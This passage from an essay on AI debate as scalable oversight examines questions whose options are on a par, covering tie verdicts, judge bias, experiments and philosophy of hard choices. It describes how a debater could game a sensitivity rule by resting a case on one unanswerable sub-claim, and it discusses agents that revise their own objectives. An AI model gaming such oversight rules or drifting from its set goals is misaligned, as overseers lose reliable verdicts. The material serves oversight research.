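In the middle row, "neither" would be false only if Alice had miscounted at least 41 of the 50 weights or at least 40 of the 49, so ρ is 50/41 + 49/40. In the last row, one miscounted weight could make the answer false. With a limit of 4 on ρ, only the middle row would pass. The difference is partly due to the rules, since the rule for "neither" leaves a wide margin and a bare majority leaves none.

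If the agreed way of combining claims allows it, Alice can get around the sensitivity rule by resting her whole case on the single sub-claim that the correct weight is above 0.5. With one sub-claim, ρ is only 1, so her case passes, and the judge has to answer the question that nobody can settle. The rule catches fragile combinations of evidence, but a debater can still leave an entire hard comparison to the judge.

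*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) describes a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute that would make this move harder. Bob may rewrite the judge's answers to up to a small fraction ε of the questions the judge might face. If the debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives these changes. A case that depends on a single answer about the correct weight would not survive.

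But good cases may fail as well. A comment under the post points out that the answers relevant to a question may be a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so Bob could rewrite them all. Even "A+ is better than A" might then be impossible to defend. One reply suggests raising ε until debate stops making progress on useful tasks, then lowering it slightly. That would keep debate useful but wouldn't show how often judges are wrong about values.

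### Scores, ties and withheld verdicts

Developers could give the judge more verdicts to choose from instead of adding an answer for the debaters. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar change to the debaters' arguments. When a case combines several pieces of weak evidence, each debater would have to state its confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated that confidence. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

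A statement such as "I am 60% confident that A is better" makes sense when the options have a ranking that the debater is unsure of. If A and B are on a par, a well-informed debater should have almost no confidence in either "A is better" or "B is better". The debater cannot express that opinion on a scale that runs from "certainly A" to "certainly B".

Graded verdicts also may not change which answer the debaters learn to give. Suppose the judge gives 60 points to A and 40 to B, where previously A would have won 60% of the debates. A debater's average reward is the same as before, so the debaters still learn to always answer A. The main benefit is that a model trained to predict the judge's scores would give A 60 points, which shows a slight preference rather than a certain win.

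An exact 50–50 verdict makes a real difference. Suppose the judge gives all 100 points to the better option when there is one, and splits them equally when neither is better. If B is on a par with both A and A+, a debater's scores are:

| Debater's answer | Opponent answers A+ | Opponent answers A | Opponent answers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 |

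At equilibrium, the debaters never answer A and may mix A+ and B in any proportion. Under the forced verdicts in the earlier example, they answered A as often as A+.

The result holds for any finite set of options, provided that "better than" is transitive. If an option isn't maximal, some maximal option is better than it. A maximal option never scores below 50, because nothing is better than it. A debater who ever gave the inferior answer would therefore lose on average to an opponent who always gave the maximal one, and no opponent can exploit a debater who sticks to maximal options. Honest ties thus lead debaters to the options a person may choose, without favouring any of them.

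However, the ties have to be exact. If the judge gave A+ 51 points to B's 49, the debaters would learn to always answer A+. Letting the judge declare that neither option is better, and recording every such verdict as 50–50, would be safer. But if there is a hidden ranking, this discards any weak evidence the judge had about it.

A 50–50 verdict is also ambiguous, because the judge might think the options are equal, not know which is better, or think they are on a par. Comparing B with A+, a slightly improved version of A, can show whether A and B are equal. If they were equal, A+ would score 100 against B, but if they are on a par, it still scores 50. A system that gives each option a single score and always favours the higher one can't learn the pattern for parity, because A and B would need the same score and A+ a higher one, so A+ would have to beat B.

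Developers can also withhold a verdict. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. In the protocol they consider, a question gets no answer if small changes in the estimated probabilities of the sub-claims would change the result. This avoids a false answer, but they acknowledge in a note that the protocol isn't very useful if it leaves a large fraction of the important questions unanswered. Withholding an answer is also less informative than answering "neither", because it doesn't show whether more evidence would help.

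### Costly truths and questions with no truth

Researchers commenting on the online version of the safety case discussed which questions debate should leave alone. Wei Dai worried that debates would confront human judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. People handle such questions by philosophical reasoning, which is slow, and they can accept bad arguments that are later hard to talk them out of. Geoffrey Irving broadly agreed and described a search for protocols that report uncertainty when a new class of questions differs too much from those people usually answer well.

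Dai doubted that formal theories could fill the gap, because we can see that our theories are wrong on some questions but can't say precisely where they are right. A later respondent was more hopeful and compared the situation to Newtonian physics. Physicists knew the speeds and distances at which they had tested Newton's theory, and they began to notice its limits long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. Debaters might likewise convince a judge that a question lies outside a theory's reliable range, even if the judge could never follow the better theory. People would then have to do without some of what the AI systems know, which the respondent accepts as long as success doesn't depend on that knowledge.

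In the two-policy example, a range of weights is defensible. Judges can rely on comparisons that come out the same at every weight in that range and set the others aside. But they need to know which weights are defensible, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about the policies.

Martín Soto, a researcher who has worked at the UK AI Security Institute, thought Dai's worry combined two separate problems. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of computation to find. These can be a problem for debate, but Soto expects the problem to appear sooner in technical subjects than in philosophy. For other questions "there is literally no ground truth", and people have to weigh their intuitions and work out what they want to do. Soto puts ethics and decision theory in this group. Soto thinks choosing badly there could waste most of the value of the future, but that this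 has nothing to do with whether debate works in the technical sense.

The distinction is useful, and a hidden ranking of two policies would fit the first description if enough argument could reveal it. But parity fits neither description. If A and B are on a par, it is true that neither is better, and a judge may be able to work this out with little effort by considering a few small improvements to the options.

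The two problems are also less separate than Soto suggests. Someone has to decide whether a question has an answer that is hard to find or no answer at all, and the people who most need debate are those who can't tell. Debaters could argue about which it is, if the rules let them win by doing so.

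## What experiments show about debates without an agreed answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* is the main study of AI debate on questions with no agreed answer. In it, AI models argued about moral dilemmas and contested opinions. The researchers couldn't measure accuracy, so they measured how often the judge chose the same side, which speaker won, and whether debaters did better when defending positions they had said they believed.

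### Debates on moral and contested questions

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* began with 300 questions. Two hundred were moral scenarios from the MoralChoice collection, some with an obvious answer and some without. Another 50 were dilemmas from cognitive science papers, and 50 were contested questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question five times, under instructions to take a clear stance. The researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

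In the debates, each model argued for three turns of about 200 words and could not concede. The judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, had to name one side as right. The researchers compared three formats. In simultaneous debates, the debaters write each round's arguments without seeing each other's. In sequential debates, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying. In consultancy, a single adviser defends one side and the judge asks questions.

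| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share of verdicts for the judge's usual side | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |

The last column matters because the more common verdict always gets at least half the total, and with only eight verdicts, chance alone puts its share well above half. The judge was clearly not guessing, but its verdicts could have been stable for several reasons. On some of the 145 questions, one side was simply right, such as when the question was whether a judge should accept a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. On harder questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku may have had an opinion that the arguments rarely changed. The researchers favour this explanation, but they couldn't check it because they didn't ask for the model's opinion before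 the debates.

A later study by several of the same researchers shows that an AI judge can keep its opinion through a debate, or even hold it more strongly afterward. Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 either an accurate or a false general belief about a technology before it judged debates on specific claims. Debate raised its accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was accurate, and lowered it from 13.1% to 8.1% when the belief was false. When Gemini 2.5 Pro started with a false belief, however, debate raised its accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, so how far debate can change a judge's opinion depends on which model is judging.

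The way the researchers selected their questions also limits what the stable verdicts can show about parity. If two options are on a par, their value gives a model no reason to choose one over the other, so a change of wording could easily change its answer. The rewording test probably removed many such questions, though not all, since a model with a slight but consistent preference would pass. Still, more than half the questions were removed, and the 84.5% covers only those on which four AI models had firm opinions.

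### Speaking order and belief

In the sequential debates, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings of models. Each pair held 290 debates, so an unbiased judge would have given the second speaker about 145 wins. The obvious reason for the advantage is that the second speaker has an extra chance to rebut and gets the last word.

The design allows another explanation for the second speakers' wins. Before each sequential debate, the first speaker read a description of a judge whose views clashed with its own, then chose a side. The models often switched to the side this judge would favour, leaving the second speaker with the side the first speaker believed. But the real judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no such views and was told to be objective. If it shared the debaters' usual opinions, second speakers would have won partly because they had the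 side it already preferred. Each model spoke first in some of the debates, but that doesn't balance the sides between first and second speakers.

The detective debates run by Liu and colleagues can't show whether human judges have the same bias. They used four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The debater who accused the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so any effect of the order couldn't be separated from differences between the stories.

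Order effects can fade as a debate goes on. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three AI agents, one Republican, one Democrat and one neutral, discussed abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible speaking orders. In the early rounds, all the agents expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican opened and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, it made little difference whether the opening speaker had been neutral or partisan. These studies give good reason to run every debate in both orders, though they don't support a general rule that the first or last speaker wins.

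All four models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* won more often when defending what they had said they believed. The paper presents this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The result may show something about sincerity, but a sincere debater can still be wrong. If the debaters and the judge have similar opinions, perhaps because developers trained them on similar text, a debater defending its own belief is usually also defending the judge's.

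Another result from the same study fits this explanation. The researchers asked a GPT-5 model to compare one debater's arguments for its own view with the same debater's arguments against that view. GPT-5 rated the insincere arguments clearer, more relevant and better supported. If debaters had won with their own views because they argued better for them, we would expect the sincere arguments to be rated higher. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, but that doesn't explain why those arguments lost.

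### Debates whose answers researchers can check

Debate has a better record on controversial questions of fact. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block fewer droplets than surgical ones. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o with access to sources argued for "true" and "false", and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a single adviser. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with an adviser.

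Human judges also became more accurate in a study by Carro and colleagues. Among people who had read a debate, accuracy was 61.3% overall and 75.0% among those who reported at least 85% confidence. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

These gains don't carry over to options on a par. The researchers could call a change of mind an improvement only because they knew which claim was true. If neither policy is better, a judge who switches from A to B has only replaced one false belief with another. Choosing confident judges would then mean choosing people who are confidently wrong, and adding judges would only improve the estimate of which way people lean.

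*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, where one model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate beat consultancy for three of the pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The researchers leave open whether this holds in fuzzier domains. When the judge must choose "A" or "B" and neither is better, the critic cannot be better at identifying the right answer, because there isn't one. If the rules also allow a verdict of "neither", the critic could still be better than the judge at recognising when it applies.

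### Judges who may declare a tie

AI judges that are allowed to declare ties may not do so when they should. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Five models answered the questions directly, compared two short written answers, scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and judged three-round debates. They could remain neutral in every role.

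The models were most neutral when answering directly. On matters of taste, GPT-4o's share of neutral responses was 34 percentage points lower when it judged a debate than when it answered directly, and 75 points lower when it compared two answers without a debate. On moral dilemmas, the drops were about the same, at 53 points for debate and 54 for comparison.

The rate of ties depended almost entirely on the judge. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared ties in 8% to 11% of debates, GPT-4o in 33% to 40%, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever models supplied the arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also the judge in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, so allowing ties in that experiment might have made little difference.

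Some questions that people disagree about, such as whether there are parallel universes, presumably still have a right answer, so a tie isn't always the right verdict. A reluctance to declare ties can be a strength. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of responses and called only 3.9% of them ties. GPT-5 had given many of these pairs equal scores when it rated the responses one at a time, although one response was better by the study's reference standard. When it compared those pairs directly, it almost always chose one and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that its separate ratings had missed.

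To interpret a tie, researchers need to know what kind of pair the judge compared. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as correct when two answers differ only in how they display citations, and as a loss of information when one answer is moderately better. For hard comparisons, it is difficult to find pairs that everyone agrees have no ranking.

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) avoid this problem by constructing such pairs formally. They told four models how a person ranks single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. For some pairs, the ranking doesn't determine the answer. For example, if someone prefers an apple to a pear and a pear to a plum, we can't tell whether they would rather have the apple or the pear and the plum together. In almost every such pair, all four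 models chose the bundle containing the best single item, usually without mentioning that they had assumed this rule. They did so even when that bundle had one item and the other had twenty.

In a related task, the models had to decide whether one item was preferred to another, and the stated comparisons didn't always settle the answer. Offering the option "not enough information" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise the unsettled cases, but led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option even when the comparisons implied an answer. So debaters could learn to overuse "neither" with one judge and underuse it with another. The results show that a model can fail to notice when its information supports no ranking. The pairs aren't examples of parity, though, because the missing facts are about a person's preferences.

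Researchers can also ask judges to mark every acceptable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show how much a forced choice can hide. Consider two groups of raters:

- In the first group, 60% accept only A and 40% accept only B.
- In the second, 20% accept only A, 20% accept only B and 60% accept both. Two-thirds of those who accept both name A when they have to choose.

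When raters must choose one option, A gets 60% in both groups, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.6. When they mark every option they accept, A gets 60% and B 40% in the first group, but both get 80% in the second. The difference has practical effects. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model the usual method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several acceptable answers. A rater who marks both options is also closer to answering "Which may I choose?" than "Which is better?"

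### Indecision that looks like inconsistency

An AI judge that rarely declares ties may still show indecision by changing its verdict when the arguments are presented in a different order. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two Gemma 4 models compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The larger model declared a tie in only 0.4% of pairs. It changed its verdict with the order 16.6% of the time when people had rated the arguments almost equally, but only 2.6% of the time when people strongly preferred one. The smaller model's figures were 35.1% and 22.7%, so many of its reversals probably came from limited ability rather than from close comparisons.

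Reversals are thus a rough sign that a comparison is hard, but training can reduce them without improving the model's judgment. The researchers used dilemmas from classic novels to train the smaller model to write arguments that it would itself rate highly. On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, its reversals fell from 14.3% to 6.6%. Yet it sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0%, compared with 45.3% before), accepted a user's framing more often, and became slightly worse at matching fables to their morals. A debate judge trained to be consistent could give steady verdicts between options on a par while becoming no better at recognising that they are on a par.

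Circular verdicts are another possible sign. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models choose repeatedly between items, including people a runaway car might kill. One model usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

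Random mistakes around a single ranking can produce an occasional cycle, so the researchers used a stricter test. If a model picks X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, then a single ranking with independent random errors implies

P(X over Z) ≥ max[P(X over Y), P(Y over Z)].

The models broke this rule too often for a single ranking to explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the question fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted their choices better. This looks like Rabinowicz's account of parity, in which several rankings are permissible. But the same pattern appeared when some models compared the populations of American cities, which have a correct ranking. Such a mixture can therefore reflect confusion about facts as well as competing values.

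In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4-Turbo also gave more circular verdicts when the models it was comparing were more evenly matched. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo gave many regardless of the gap in performance. A circular verdict alone can't show whether the options were hard to rank or the judge was poor at ranking them.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a small-improvement test on language models. It had models choose between investment portfolios. They almost always made a choice, and their odds of picking a portfolio changed smoothly as the portfolio gradually changed. When two portfolios were nearly identical, however, several models chose largely by position. We would expect the smooth change from a noisy ranking, but judges with a range of defensible weights would produce it too. Forced choices between gradually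 changing options therefore can't show on their own whether the options are on a par.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to combine a debate with a small improvement to one of the options. In a basic experiment, some judges would read a debate over A and B, and others would read a debate over A+ and B, where A+ is a modestly improved A. Half the judges of each debate would have to name a winner, and the other half could also answer "neither". Each debate would run in both speaking orders, which makes eight groups of judges.

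The judges should be human, because AI models differ so much in how often they call a tie. Each person should judge only one debate, so that nobody tries to make a second verdict fit the first. They should also give an opinion before reading the debate, which *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* did not require of its judge. The answer "neither" should be split into "equally good", "neither is better, but they are not equal" and "I can't tell", because people in Messerli and Reuter's survey could not say that they were merely unsure.

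As *When Order Matters* (2026) points out, a later speaker responds to what came before, so reversing the speaking order produces a different debate. Swapping two speeches on the page is therefore not enough. That study's design, which mirrors the order while keeping the models, questions and rules fixed, would work here too.

The experiment also needs pairs of options that are easier to compare. Two similar law firms could serve as a near-tie, and a good and a poor law firm as a clear ranking. The expected results are:

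| Pair | When judges must name a winner | When "neither" is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Two similar law firms | The improved firm goes from about half the verdicts to most of them | "Neither" is common at first and rare after the improvement |
| Law and music | The improvement changes the shares only slightly | "Neither" stays common after the improvement |
| A good and a poor law firm | The good firm wins with or without a small improvement to the other | "Neither" is rare throughout |

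Comparing judges' opinions before and after the debate would show what the arguments add. If judges start out undecided between law and music because they lack facts, a good debate should lead many of them to the same choice, whoever speaks first. If their choices depend on who speaks first, the debate has produced decisions without giving a reason for them. A forced verdict for A+ is only weak evidence of its merits if reversing the speakers changes more verdicts than improving A to A+ does.

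Detecting a slight change in the shares would take many judges. In the two-policy example, improving A raised its share of verdicts against B from 50% to 62.5%. Researchers would need about 245 judges per comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. Two comparisons, each run with two sets of permitted verdicts, would require nearly 1,000 people for a single hard pair, about twice the 507 whom Carro and colleagues recruited for all their human experiments. For the law firms, about 25 judges per comparison would be enough to detect a rise from 50% to 85%.

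## How a choice is settled when argument does not settle it

A debate over A, B and A+ can show that nobody should choose A, because A+ is better. If the remaining options, A+ and B, are on a par, no further argument will show that either is better, but the person who asked still has to choose between them.

Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, describes as appealing the idea that we may choose any option that isn't worse than another. On this view, someone who knows that neither law nor music is the worse career may choose either. That choice can still be agonising, while choosing between a lemon tart and an eclair rarely is. Tenenbaum argues that several theories of incommensurability can't explain why some of these choices are hard.

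### Committing to an option

Chang argues that once the facts provide no further reasons, the person has to create one. *Hard Choices* distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the will (such as the salary a legal career would bring), from will-based reasons, which come from a commitment. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gains a new reason to pursue it, and may then have most reason to become a philosopher, which wasn't true before.

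Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense can be kept private and withdrawn a moment later. Given reasons limit the reasons a commitment can create, so nobody can will themselves a reason to commit murder. Chang also doesn't think anyone is required to commit. People can drift into an option without committing to it, and doing so doesn't go against their given reasons.

We can picture a commitment as settling on a weight. The Wellcome Centre for Ethics and Humanities applies Chang's idea to medical decisions, such as a child's treatment, and describes people as committing to care about some values more than others. In the two-policy example, someone who commits to liberty might settle on a weight of 0.55, which puts policy A ahead of policy B.

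Commitment explains how people can stand behind a choice once they have made it, but it doesn't help them choose. If there were better reasons for 0.55 than for 0.45, the policies wouldn't have been on a par.

### Stopping for human input

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects machines to make more and more choices for us, as banks' algorithms already do with mortgages. She argues that if machines are to share our values, they must recognise hard choices too. She proposes that in such a choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she accepts that a machine could predict how a person would commit. But if the person never actually commits, the machine's values will diverge from the person's.

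In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Even if none of these choices is bad, the child loses a part in deciding what kind of person to become.

An adviser trained by debate could easily stop and present A+ and B with the best case for each, but knowing when to stop is harder. Chang says that a coin toss is always permissible, as far as the options themselves are concerned, when a choice involves uncertainty, incomparability or indeterminacy, but never when the options are on a par. To follow this rule, the adviser would need to identify which of these it faced, and a small-improvement test can't show that. A cautious developer would have the adviser stop whenever the judge remains undecided, including in many cases where Chang would allow a coin toss.

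### What an optimising system can recognise

Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, agrees with Chang that AI systems overlook hard choices but finds Chang's account too vague about which systems it covers. Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, revised in 2026, starts instead from how AI agents choose. The first difficulty, which Wang calls the Identification Problem, is that agents built to optimise can't tell incommensurable options from equal ones.

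Suppose an agent has to choose between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. Engineers usually have it do one of two things:

- **Combine the objectives.** The agent multiplies each objective by a weight and adds the results. Each city gets one number, so one city wins or they tie.
- **List the trade-offs.** The agent keeps every option that no other option matches or beats on all objectives while beating it on at least one. Both cities stay on the list.

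The first method assumes that every pair of options has a ranking. The second avoids this assumption but can't separate hard choices from easy ones. Wang points out that the second method's list would keep both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because preventing the Holocaust doesn't provide cake. Two options that a person finds exactly equal can also both stay on the list.

Wang's proposed remedy is an ensemble, a set of scoring models that each use a different permissible weighting. If they all favour one option, the agent prefers it. If they disagree, the agent reports a hard choice. For the two policies, models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on liberty are enough:

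| Options compared | Scores at 0.4 | Scores at 0.6 | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5.6 and 6.4 | 6.4 and 5.6 | Hard choice |
| A+ and B | 5.8 and 6.4 | 6.6 and 5.6 | Hard choice |
| A with 0.9 added to both scores, and B | 6.5 and 6.4 | 7.3 and 5.6 | The improved A is better |

The ensemble therefore passes the small-improvement test, which no single score can pass. Each member is an ordinary optimiser, so the Identification Problem affects agents with one fixed weighting or a bare list of trade-offs, but not every system engineers could build by optimising.

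However, the ensemble can't distinguish hard choices from uncertainty. Wang rejects detecting hard choices by how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, because uncertainty and equality can also produce an even spread. The ensemble can detect equality, since equally good options get equal scores from every model. But its models would disagree in the same way if one weight were correct and the developers didn't know which. Wang replies that the ensemble assumes there is no correct weight, but that is the developers' interpretation of the disagreement, and they need some other argument for it.

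### Debaters that argue in words

Wang doesn't think the argument about optimisation applies directly to language models. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text, not choosing a holiday for itself. It can describe the choice as hard and list the respects in which each city is better. Wang doesn't count this as making a choice, and says that no study has shown a language model identifying options as incommensurable rather than equal or uncertain.

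However, a debater has to make and defend true statements about the options rather than choose between them. Training does make it a kind of optimiser, but it optimises its chance of winning, which can be fully ordered even when the two cities are not. If the rules reward "neither is better" when it is true, a debater can learn to say so without having to resolve a hard choice. The problem affects the judge more directly, because a model that predicts verdicts by giving each answer one score has the limitation Wang describes.

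Developers could train models on examples that people have labelled as hard. Wang doubts that this is practical, because few people know the concept of incommensurability and a small group of experts would be unrepresentative. But people don't need the concept to make the three comparisons in a small-improvement test.

In *How Not to Characterize a Hard Choice*, Reuter and Messerli (2017) found that the comparisons can interfere with each other. They asked people to name two drinks, events or courses of study that they couldn't rank, then offered a 5% discount on one. Some still couldn't choose between the two. When these people compared the discounted option with the same option at full price, only 6 of 21 preferred the discount for drinks, 3 of 14 for events and 17 of 29 for courses. Among people who answered only this last question, between 85% and 91% preferred the discount. Many people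 who had just said that the discount didn't settle the hard choice apparently kept treating it as irrelevant. Developers who collect such labels should therefore ask for the comparisons separately.

### When nobody can be asked

Even an agent that recognises a hard choice may be unable to settle it. Wang calls this the Resolution Problem. In Wang's sense, an agent with no preference resolves a choice when it forms one through deliberation that changes its own priorities. Sartre's student could do this by becoming someone for whom fighting matters most. Wang argues that current AI agents can't do this and can only pick arbitrarily, because people set their objectives, or at least the rules by which those objectives change.

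Asking a person, as Chang proposes, isn't always possible. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause accidents. Wang raises the same concern about automated trading, healthcare and military systems. People already rely on ordinary software that can't recognise hard choices, so Wang doesn't count that inability as a fault in itself. It matters more in AI because AI systems are often more general and less closely supervised.

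One alternative is to build agents that can revise their own objectives. Wang thinks this might improve accountability, if it ever makes sense to hold an AI agent accountable. The risks are that the agent's goals drift from ours, that its decisions become harder to interpret, and that it makes trade-offs people would rather make themselves. Wang reaches no verdict. An adviser needs this ability much less than a car does, because its user can make the choice.

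### Tossing a coin

The remaining possibility is to pick at random, which is quick, takes little effort, and may be fair. Chang thinks it is the wrong way to settle any choice between options on a par. Wang thinks it is entirely appropriate for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, though often unfitting for a choice like the student's. Chang's position is hard to reconcile with her view of drifting. If people can drift into a career without acting against their given reasons, it isn't clear why choosing one by flipping a coin would be worse.

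Reuter and Messerli asked 146 people to name two options they couldn't rank. They counted the choice as simple if a 5% discount settled it and as hard if it didn't. They then asked whether a coin toss would be an appropriate way to decide between the original options.

| Choice | Accepted a coin toss, simple case | Accepted a coin toss, hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 of 33 (64%) | 11 of 21 (52%) |
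| Two events | 18 of 24 (75%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Two courses of study | 14 of 25 (56%) | 15 of 29 (52%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Across the three choices, 65% accepted a coin toss in simple cases and 58% in hard ones, but the sample is too small to rule out a real gap of 20 points. Still, a majority accepted a coin toss in every hard case, so the claim that people generally reject one looks false.

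The importance of the choice made a clearer difference. In another study, people named two countries they couldn't rank as places to live. For a one-year stay, 62 of 83 (75%) accepted a coin toss to decide, compared with 39 of 78 (50%) for a 25-year stay. One person who rejected a coin toss for choosing a course wrote, "Can't leave a major decision to random chance."

These results suggest that people object to a coin toss because a lot is at stake, whether or not the options are equal. On that view, an adviser could offer to pick a restaurant at random but should leave a choice of career to the user. The results don't refute Chang, who is making a claim about what people should do.

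Random picking also avoids a problem with forced verdicts, which can teach debaters to give everyone the same answer when two are acceptable. If an adviser tossed a fair coin between law and music, it would recommend law to about half its users and music to the rest. It should tell them about the coin toss, because otherwise they would think it had judged one career to be better.

Chance also weakens the link between an agent and its actions, which Wang counts as a loss of accountability. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that such responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. This is easier to accept for a tragic choice that someone has to make quickly than for a policy that officials have months to consider.

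### Choices that affect many people

As Boot noted, a divided public has no common will, so it can't commit to a policy as one person can. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) extends Chang's idea from one person to everyone affected by an AI system. Weighing the options then becomes "inherently political", because people differ in their interests, their power and how they see the problem. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to look for hard choices while designing a system and to give the people affected a way to object, rather than choose on everyone's behalf. In their view, dissent shows that the design needs to change.

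Wang's example of allocating donor livers shows how analysis can narrow a choice that policymakers then make. Sending a liver further can help sicker patients and reduce differences between regions, but it costs more and takes longer, and the delay can damage the organ. Researchers used records of past US transplants to simulate hundreds of allocation rules. They ruled out any rule if another did better on some outcome and no worse on the others, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers adopt a rule, it ranks patients automatically whenever a liver becomes available.

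This partly answers Wang's worry about speed. People can choose the rule before the system runs, so it doesn't have to stop for their input at each case. A public body could similarly decide in advance how a self-driving car should weigh a passenger's delay against a small risk to a cyclist. The approach fails for trade-offs nobody foresaw, so the system still needs a default for those.

A vote does not answer Boot's objection that nobody has shown the losing side's reasons to be weaker. But the losers can be told that the procedure was fair and that they may try to reverse the result. The strength of this answer depends on whether they really had a say, which is why Dobbe and colleagues pay attention to unequal power. Before the vote, a debate can narrow the options by showing that policy C is worse than the other two, and it can show voters what they would give up by choosing either of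 those.

### Swaps that end in a loss

If people settle each choice separately, by a new commitment, a coin toss or a vote, the series can leave them worse off. Suppose someone has policy A+ and receives two offers, a day apart:

| Offer | Weight they put on liberty that day | Scores | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap A+ for B | 0.45 | A+ 6.0, B 6.2 | Take B |
| Swap B for A | 0.55 | B 5.8, A 6.2 | Take A |

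As with the swaps that turned hot tea into lukewarm tea, each step seems permissible, but the person ends up with A instead of A+. Chang calls this a value pump.

The loss can be much larger than the small improvement. Someone who starts with B could swap it for a version of A with 0.79 taken off both scores, because that version beats B by 5.61 to 5.60 at a weight of 0.6. They could then swap that for a version of B with 1.58 taken off both scores, which wins by 4.82 to 4.81 at a weight of 0.4. Two swaps that each looked permissible have lowered the score by 1.58 points at every weight, and nothing prevents further swaps of the same kind.

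A lasting commitment would prevent this, since no single weight supports both swaps in either series. But *Hard Choices* distinguishes commitments from "resolute choices", which take account of the past and bind the person in future. A commitment that can lapse overnight does not protect the person the next day.

Tossing a coin doesn't prevent exploitation either, though it slows the losses. Reuter and Messerli report an argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that people who choose at random in hard cases will escape exploitation. But suppose a trader keeps offering the two swaps and charges a small fee to turn A back into A+. Someone who always accepts pays the fee after every two offers. Someone who tosses a coin over each offer pays it after every four, on average.

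What does stop them is the rule that would protect the tea drinker: never accept anything worse than what you have already turned down.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over this rule. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses such series of trades to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank every pair of options. Elliott Thornley replies that an agent with unranked options can avoid the losses by following the rule, and Sami Petersen has worked out a formal version.

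Gustafsson's argument relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that what it is rational to do now depends only on what can still happen. Two people might both have B and be able to swap it for A, even though one gave up A+ yesterday and the other never had it. Neither can get A+ now, so their futures are identical, and the principle implies that they may do the same things, but the rule treats them differently.

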